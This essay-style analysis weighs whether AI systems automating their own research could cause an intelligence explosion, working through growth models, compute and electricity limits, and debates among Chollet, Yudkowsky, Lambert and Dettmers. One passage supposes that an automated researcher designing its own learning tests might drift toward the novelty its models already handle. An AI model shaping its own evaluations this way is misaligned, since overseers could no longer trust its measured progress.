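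Generality Labs audited the benchmark and complained that the setup for memory and note-taking holds models back, so models may be able to learn more than their results show. Judging by those results, current models do learn from practice on a long and unfamiliar task, but not very much, and they seem to stop improving quite soon. An automated researcher that worked this way would benefit from its first few experiments on a new problem and then tend to repeat itself.

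### Whether research could produce a better learner

Tom Davidson argues that people show efficient learning is possible. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. This comparison overstates the teenager's efficiency because it leaves out 16 years of watching traffic and moving around. Chollet's formula would count the relevant part of those years as priors, just as it would count a model's pretraining.

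Chollet's own view offers a possible reply to sceptics who object that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years preparing the teenager's brain. He argues that natural selection could write only a small amount of knowledge into human DNA, most of which other primates share. If he is right, people learn efficiently mainly because they have a good method of learning, which researchers might find. Davidson's example shows that there is something to find, but not how long finding it will take.

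Davidson expects automated researchers to quickly find a more efficient way of learning skills, and expects it to transfer to other fields. Law and medicine need different skills, but a person who moves from one to the other doesn't start from nothing. An AI system that quickly learned to practise law, play Pokémon and predict the results of drug research would probably have found a general way of learning. Reed's objection about missing data would still apply.

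The history of ARC offers some evidence on Reed's other doubt, about whether automated researchers could find new paradigms. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the breakthrough on the first test to models that reason before answering, after years in which larger models had made little difference. It traces those models to a technique that began as software wrapped around GPT-3. So a change of paradigm can start as a fairly small trick that someone tries and measures, which an automated researcher might do well. But people found this technique. Chollet has also shortened his forecast for general AI but still thinks current systems lack something important.

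Patel thinks AI could automate its own development before anyone solves the problem. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. He expects AI systems that are unusually good at machine learning research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. These systems could themselves be narrow, inefficient learners, because AI research has measurable targets that a company can train them on.

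This reply is consistent with most of what Chollet says about skill. If developers can give models skill in any field where they have enough knowledge and a reliable way to check results, they can give them a good deal of skill at AI research. A model with that skill could then work on better training algorithms, including ones that learn from less data. *ARC-AGI-3* agrees that current models can automate such fields, but says that they still depend on human intelligence in unfamiliar ones. The dispute is therefore over how much of AI research is unfamiliar, and whether people can do that part without slowing the rest.

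Learning speed can be a target too, as Patel suggests with his test of how fast a system masters a new video game. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how quickly companies can improve a measured ability, but the measure works only while the games are new. ARC Prize employed a studio to invent the games and had ten people try each one. An automated researcher building better learners would need a steady supply of such tests. If it designed them itself, it might gradually choose the kinds of novelty that its models already handled well.

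## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

An AI company could solve these problems of learning and testing and still not progress any faster. Chollet's fifth premise is that self-improving systems meet bottlenecks, and he supports it with existing systems. Robots help make better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their returns. He argues that such systems don't explode, partly because opposing forces arise, and his main example is science.

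### Whether science advances in a straight line

Chollet wrote in 2017 that scientific progress is "measurably linear". He compared physics before and after 1950, and claimed that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920 and that medicine had improved at a steady rate for decades. He attributes this to the growth of knowledge, which means researchers have more to learn, so they train for longer and specialize more narrowly. He also thinks coordination gets harder as the parts of a system get smarter. More recently, he suggested on X that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. This is a stronger claim, because a company could not escape such a limit by removing the bottlenecks around its AI.

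In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky "broadly" agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He mostly blames human bureaucracies, which he does not expect to hold back a single well-coordinated machine, and he allows that physics may be running out of discoveries. On coordination, he again points to the gap between chimpanzees and people, and adds that our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, which he takes as evidence that extra brain size was becoming more useful.

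Yudkowsky may have conceded too much. Boaz Barak thinks science has been accelerating. Chollet expected "better brains" to make no qualitative difference, but his claim about mathematics looks wrong in hindsight, since AI systems settled both the unit distance conjecture and a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

The disagreement is hard to settle because scientific progress has no agreed unit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates the problem with chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating, while its odds grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries of physics doesn't use any scale,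 so it can't show whether progress in physics was linear or exponential.

The same problem affects a calculation from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than linearly. According to the post, designing machines very plausibly has diminishing returns like those in chess. This is a fair reply to Good's "unquestionably", but returns that diminish in rating points may not diminish in odds.

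### Exponential growth with ever more researchers

Chollet also claims that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky answers that world economic output is a counterexample. The economy has kept growing exponentially, and when an input such as wheat might have run short, people produced more of it or found a way around the shortage. This disproves the general claim, but it doesn't show that an economy can grow exponentially just by improving itself, because the numbers of workers, machines and researchers grew too.

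In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues conclude more generally that steady growth takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

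Chollet and Yudkowsky could therefore both be partly right. Exponential progress is real, but it has required rapidly growing human research effort. An intelligence explosion would require AI to supply that growing effort itself.

Human history offers a rough precedent. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. This feedback loop weakened once richer societies began to have fewer children. An AI company that turned better software into more AI researchers would restore it, and could add researchers much faster than people have children.

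### A model of the loop

Economists usually describe such loops with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train. Let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work and getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress 29% more slowly after efficiency has doubled. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. When growth is steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

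Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software which is cheaper to train is also cheaper to run. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if r is above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With β at 0.75, each takes about 11% more. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

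| β | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 15.3 months | 8.3 years |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal in the long run but fairly little at first. Even when r is 1.2, efficiency has to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) before the growth rate doubles, and when r is 0.8, the same improvement still happens within a decade.

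The size of the initial jump may matter more. Suppose automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight. With λ at 0.6, growth would immediately be four times as fast. With r at 0.8, it would then slow down, but efficiency would improve ten-thousandfold before growth fell back to its old rate. Many people would call that an explosion, even though growth would be slowing after the initial jump. The calculation assumes that extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

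### How long each cycle takes

With r above 1, the times for successive doublings add up to a finite total. In the example with r at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about seven and a half years. Ray Solomonoff described a simpler case in 1985. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling will take them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the computers' speed would become infinite after four years.

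*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this result depends on the "generation time", the time one cycle of self-improvement takes. If cycles cannot be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into a year. Each brings a finite gain, so efficiency can grow faster than exponentially but can never become infinite. A three-month training run sets such a minimum for some improvements, but others, such as changes to the software around a model, have much shorter cycles.

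Nobody seriously expects infinite efficiency, so this result mainly shows where the equations stop being useful. They could still describe many doublings accurately before that point. The paper also notes that the equations account for additional AI researchers but not smarter ones, so they may understate how fast progress could be.

### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has roughly tripled every year. This puts r at about 1, exactly on the threshold, but both figures are very uncertain. The estimates of efficiency growth that they collect range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply:

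| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is just as hard to estimate. Leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If effort doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be 1.6. But AI's share of the effort has recently grown very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, r could be well below 1.

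There is also some evidence that better algorithms help mostly in larger training runs. Companies were buying more chips throughout the period these estimates cover, so the same research might have achieved less if the number of chips had stayed fixed.

### How strong the loop is now

The threshold of 1 applies once AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two more numbers, one for how much ability a gain in efficiency brings and one for how much research effort a gain in ability brings. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

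On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each point adds about 15% to research effort, because 4.5 points then roughly double it. The best available figure is about 9% per point, from a staff survey at Anthropic that probably overstates AI's help. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half, and the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself.

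This conclusion is fragile. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the loop needs only 7% a point, less than the 9% from the survey. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to add more as models take over more of the work. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Naam and the choice of axes

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, not a machine learning researcher, gives a more sceptical estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects very rapid progress but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, although on their own figures the loop would need to be less than twice as strong. Naam presumably assumes that AI currently helps research less than the Anthropic survey suggests,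 or that research brings lower returns.

Naam also argues that AI has sharply diminishing returns despite impressive scores, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. But whether returns diminish can depend on the choice of axes, as with chess. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch index, so a chart of points against compute flattens quickly. Cunningham and colleagues instead define ability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale ability rises with compute to the power of 6.5. Neither scale is the natural one, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for or against diminishing returns.

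This objection does not undermine the estimate of five to ten times. Cunningham and colleagues point out that changing the scale of ability does not change the strength of the whole loop, because a scale on which efficiency adds more ability is also one on which each unit of ability produces less research. Anyone who rejects Naam's estimate has to dispute his inputs. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, explains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that he is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that safety debates should centre on it.

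### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert argues more from experience of training models than from growth data. His March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement* sets three conditions for RSI: models must keep producing better models in a closed loop, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. This definition is narrower than most, so Lambert can say that models are improving themselves and still deny that RSI is under way. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

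The underlying idea is the "complexity brake" described by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In the growth model, this corresponds to a large β. Allen's evidence included a study showing that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents per person are a poor measure of progress because the total can rise while the number per person falls, and because some patents matter far more than others.

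Lambert mainly worries that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already lower a model's test loss by running experiments on their own, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, researchers had high hopes for AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

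Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once, because copies of similar models tend to try similar things and people have to supervise them. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is similarly sceptical about large groups of agents. The growth model accounts for these diminishing returns through λ. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as much research effort makes progress about 63 times as fast, which is far less than proportional but still a very large gain. If models could assign tasks well, the shortage of people to do so would no longer matter, though Lambert thinks models will soon run into the same problem.

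The remaining friction is organizational. Executives have to divide scarce chips between research teams and paying customers, and Lambert doubts they would let AI systems run experiments with billions of dollars' worth of computing power entirely by themselves. He admits this is not a substantial friction. A company that feared losing to a rival might also choose differently.

Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and then routine research on models. He sees no comparable step after that, because he doubts AI will find new paradigms as important as reasoning models. Progress has not looked linear so far in 2026, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster early in the year. But Lambert predicted a huge step in 2026, and nobody has shown that AI's own research caused the faster fall. A few more years of data would test his forecast much better.

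### The part that stays slow

Lambert explains the limits on adding agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the speed-up for the whole job is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If nine tenths of AI research ran 50 times faster, research as a whole would run about 8.5 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.018)). Even if AI did the nine tenths instantly, research would be only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before.

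This is a real limit, but an 8.5-fold speed-up would fit three years of research into about four months, which meets Chan and colleagues' rough definition of an explosion.

AI might also automate the remaining tenth. If it took over nine tenths of that, 99% of the work would run 50 times faster, and research as a whole would run about 34 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the limit for a fixed division of labour, which self-improvement would keep changing. Lambert could answer that the last tenth consists of the intuition and judgement that AI is worst at. Neither side can prove its case in advance. But part of the remainder, such as the time an experiment takes to run, involves no thinking, and a smarter researcher can shorten it only by finding a quicker experiment.

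In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. He assumes that the researchers would switch to smaller and quicker experiments. Without that change, a 50-fold speedup would require thinking to make up about 98% of the work under Amdahl's law, which is implausible for a field that depends so heavily on experiments.

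Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software itself. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, its efficiency can at most double. AI may therefore produce a "growth spurt" that ends once it has improved the parts it is good at. During the spurt, progress would look much like the beginning of an explosion.

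### Training on one's own output

A different limit applies when a model trains on text its predecessor generated. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output will at best be identical to it. In practice, the successor learns from a limited sample, so rare facts can drop out and distortions can build up over generations, which researchers call model collapse. The successor may differ from its predecessor, but nothing in this process makes it better.

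The argument assumes that nothing outside the loop corrects the model. Even a small share of outside data can eventually remove the error, provided the share doesn't shrink too fast. In a simple version of the mathematics, each generation learns partly from outside data, and if the outside share is α, a fraction 1 − α of the existing error remains. Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. After 99 generations, only 1% of the original error is left, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains forever.

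The correction can come from rules or software as well as from people. The rules of Go provided it for AlphaGo Zero, and a proof checker can provide it for mathematics. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a self-improving system has to propose changes and test them against something other than its own output. They accept that a neural network could do this, and say the systems behind the Fable and Astra models already go beyond pure language modelling. Their limit therefore rules out one crude method of self-improvement that the leading companies don't rely on.

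The research that Chen and colleagues survey fits this conclusion. Systems improve themselves most where they have formal checks, such as proof checkers, and least where they rely on their own evaluations of their work. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct mistakes in their reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse.

In AI research, the outside check is usually an experiment. Models can now suggest changes to a training method far faster than anyone can test them. Better suggestions will therefore speed up research only if they reduce the number of experiments needed to find a change that works, or if a company has the computing power to run more experiments.

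## Computing power, chips and electricity

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think 1,000 times faster than other people but have only ordinary computers. They live in a virtual world and can't do new experiments in physics or biology. Waiting for computer experiments would be very frustrating for them, because a one-hour test would seem to last six weeks and a three-month training run 250 years.

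Chollet claims that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which would mean that faster thinking would hardly speed up AI research. Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment in which researchers think 1,000 times faster but their computers stay the same, and guesses that AI would advance perhaps 50 times as fast. If the researchers instead kept their normal brains and got processors that were 1,000 times faster, he expects that progress would speed up at most fivefold. He has no data for either number. Both are far below 1,000 because extra thinking or computing power is less useful when the other is scarce.

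### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists would ask how easily thinking can replace experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on trying out ideas. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a number saying how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI companies. If K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it, total research effort is:

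R = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much computing power matters relative to labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose the two weights are equal and K stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is 1/2. The square root of 100 is 10, the average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, and 5.5 squared is about 30, so research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. More labour shrinks the second term in the brackets, but the first stays at 0.5, so research effort can never more than double.

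| σ | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Complements always limit how far research effort can rise, but the limit can be very high. When σ is 0.9, research effort could in principle rise 512-fold, though a company would notice the shrinking gains from extra thinking long before it got near that limit.

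If progress is proportional to research effort, and "at most" fivefold means fivefold, Yudkowsky's two guesses fit a σ of about 0.88, with roughly twice as much weight on thinking as on computing power. His guesses therefore imply that thinking and experiments are complements, although the ceiling would be around 4,000 times the starting level.

His guess for the fast researchers may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If thinking has a weight of one third and σ is 1, a thousandfold increase in thinking raises research effort only tenfold.

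### What an explosion would require

The value of σ matters most for a software-only explosion, because the stock of chips stays fixed. In the growth model, λ accounts for duplicated work, β for ideas getting harder to find, and r is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for growth to keep accelerating are:

| σ | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | λ > β | r is above 1 |
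| exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | with equal weights, r is above 2 |
| below 1 | β < 0 | ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion almost certainly can't keep accelerating.

That still leaves room for a large temporary speed-up. With σ at 0.9 and λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress about five times as fast. If σ is instead 0.5, even unlimited thinking would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. A critic who relies on this bottleneck therefore needs evidence that σ is well below 1.

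### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from what AI companies buy. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to labour. If it can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee. In their model, when labour doubles in price relative to computing power, a company multiplies its computing power per employee by 2^σ. The multiplier is about 6 if σ is 2.58, but only about 1.4 if σ is 0.5.

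Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. Total spending on staff came from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones. For the other years and companies, they estimated wages from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites.

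Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes. But this version treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the company's best model. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close to that size, and the size keeps growing. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

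E = x × (computing power for research / computing power for training)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would be useless without more experiments.

The two versions give different results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If they were buying calculations, they shifted spending toward the input that was getting cheaper, so computing and labor look like substitutes. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they spent more on the input that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it, so the two look like complements.

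The second version is closer to how researchers describe their work, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, which makes it very hard to learn how companies respond when it does. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

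The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89 when chip prices are calculated in another way. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar to the original, but 0.89, unlike the original, is below the threshold for an explosion to be able to keep accelerating.

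The factor x in the second version measures how much researchers can learn from small trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu assume that x stays fixed, but an AI researcher that was much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small trials would raise x. It would then get more useful experiments out of the same chips, even if σ were zero.

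### Later versions of the model

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They separate experiment compute from the computing power that runs the AI researchers. A shortage of either could weaken the loop, as could a shortage of people or data. They don't choose a formula for how these inputs combine, because nobody knows much about how AI researchers will differ from human ones. Instead, they propose measuring directly how much each gain in ability adds to research.

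Cunningham and colleagues also let the supply of computing power grow. Better models bring in more revenue, which a company can spend on chips for its next round of experiments. This already happens at individual companies. The resulting acceleration would no longer come from software alone, and it would depend on how fast suppliers could deliver the chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Better AI can take over more tasks or do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs. An intelligence explosion requires fast progress on both. If AI only takes over more tasks, the company has to divide the same chips among more of them. Efficiency gains alone don't speed up the tasks left to people, which then slow the rest of the research.

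Taking over tasks and improving efficiency have separate returns to research, and both must exceed 1 for a software-only explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks (plausible range 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45–2.52), and both ranges are very wide. A software-only explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

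Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model, and the model's σ of 0.61 describes how well one research task can replace another. The 49% is therefore closer to the chance of an explosion if experiments never become a bottleneck. Adding that bottleneck would probably lower the figure.

### Dettmers's argument from physics

Dettmers thinks the limits of hardware rule out an intelligence explosion altogether. He made the argument in a December 2025 essay, "Why AGI Will Not Happen". (He disclosed a month later that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text, working from his dictation.)

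The argument starts from the claim that "computation is physical". A chip has to move numbers to the right place before it can do arithmetic on them, and the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. A processor's smallest memory cache, L1, uses the same technology as the larger L2 and L3 caches but is much faster because it is closer to where the arithmetic is done. Shrinking the transistors makes arithmetic much more efficient but movement only somewhat more efficient. Designers therefore devote almost all of a chip's area to memory. They could easily build a chip capable of far more arithmetic, but it would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

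Dettmers concludes that hardware has little room left to improve. He says graphics processors (GPUs), which most developers use to train AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to move, and using 4 bits halves it again, but few bits are then left to remove. He expects better ways of connecting chips within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

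He thinks software is near its limit too. A model has to process nearby pieces of information and bring in relevant ones from farther away. The transformer does both in about the simplest way possible, so he considers it close to physically optimal.

Dettmers also holds that linear progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. In AI, better GPUs used to supply much of that growth at a roughly steady cost. Now companies have to buy ever more chips, and he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement became physically infeasible. In his view, even a superintelligence would have to wait for engineers to develop, manufacture and test new memory, and it would find little to improve in GPUs or transformers. He expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do, but not to start runaway self-improvement.

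The points about moving data and reducing precision are the strongest part of this argument, and Dettmers has done influential research on precision. The inference from limits on chips to limits on software is much weaker. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Limits on moving data don't show that such gains are about to end.

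Dettmers undermines this step himself. He warns the leading American companies that Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, reached the frontier with few resources and might build the best model if their research advances faster than scaling does. If he is right, good ideas can replace a lot of computing power.

His own research supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 he described how a team of five had built a coding agent, starting with only 32 GPUs. Other developers typically plant bugs in working code, run tests to confirm that the bugs break something, and record a model fixing them. His team lacked the resources for that much testing, so they told a model that correct code contained a bug and recorded the improvements it made while looking for one. They then had the model try again from a written description of the supposed problem, and compared the two sets of changes instead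 of running tests. The resulting baseline beat the previous best open-source method and costs about $500 to run.

The team used ingenuity to work around a shortage of chips, but its training data came from a model built by another company with far more computing power. The low cost therefore depended on that company's large training run.

### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply within days. Fu works on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), the best training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also argued that existing models were a poor guide to what current hardware could achieve, because developers had trained them on older chips and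 had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

Dettmers could reply that many chips are idle because they're waiting for data, as his argument predicts. If so, programmers can't recover all the unused capacity. Even full use would make training only five times more efficient, which equals about 16 months of growth in computing power at the recent rate.

The gain still matters for a software-only explosion, because a company could achieve it without buying any chips, and AI might do much of the work required. In the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate between the two men, Fu said that agents are now useful even for writing kernels, which he considers among the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers also urged people to use agents or be left behind, but the two disagree about how much room for improvement remains.

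### One or two more years of scaling

By December 2026, the first of Dettmers's two years had passed, and scaling had not stopped. The computing power of the world's AI chips was doubling about every seven months, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI also had not reached the plateau that Dettmers had suggested might be near. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before, and the leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly perfect.

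The longer version of the forecast runs until December 2027, so it could still prove right. Dettmers could also argue that the gains of 2026 came from better software, and the published loss figures can't rule that out. But that would weaken his larger argument, because he also expected little from better software.

AI progress may slow later than Dettmers predicted, and continue through the slowdown. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a projection on the forum LessWrong, forecasts a large improvement in models from 2026 to 2028, then one about a third smaller from 2028 to 2031. In those last three years, pretraining compute would grow only 11-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year, and developers would run increasingly short of training data.

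### Chips and electricity in 2026

Electricity supply may slow the growth of computing power before physical limits do. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected that their use would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase.

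*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable) reports that long waits for grid connections are limiting data center growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build all of them. Power equipment is also in short supply.

Chipmakers are short of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit close to the processor and supply it with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into a single unit. The shortage of fast memory fits Dettmers's view that moving data is now the hard part of computing.

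Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older forecast, named the same two constraints on chip production. It still projected that manufacturers would expand enough for developers to train a model on the equivalent of about 100 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU, with estimates ranging from 20 million to 400 million. A company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity, but it would have to plan three to five years ahead.

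Electricity could become tight if the computing power of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, which would raise it about 390-fold in the five years to 2030. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts AI's share of data centres' electricity use at 10–20%. If AI used that share in 2025, the IEA's projection implies that its electricity use will grow five- to ninefold by 2030. Chips would then have to do roughly 45 to 80 times as much work per unit of electricity, or more if AI already uses a larger share than Forethought assumed.

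Such a large improvement in five years seems unlikely, so either AI will use more electricity than the IEA projects or computing power will grow more slowly. A slowdown would matter even if software kept improving at its present rate, because rapid growth in computing power has contributed so much to recent progress. Research done by AI would have to make up for the slowdown before progress could accelerate.

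A software-only intelligence explosion wouldn't have to wait for new power stations. But if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, an AI company couldn't quickly buy enough computing power to remove it. Research might then speed up for a few months and be held up for the next few years while new facilities were built.

### How far away the limits are

A limit on how good AI can become is different from a limit on how fast it can improve. Yudkowsky accepts that growth must end when a mind runs out of atoms and usable energy. That limit would matter little if AI could improve enormously before reaching it.

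Forethought estimated the remaining distance in terms of effective compute, which counts a gain in software efficiency as if it were extra computing power:

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | about a trillionfold (10^12) |
| Chip technology, current methods | about 100-fold (10^2) |
| Chip technology, near a basic physical limit | about a millionfold (10^6) |
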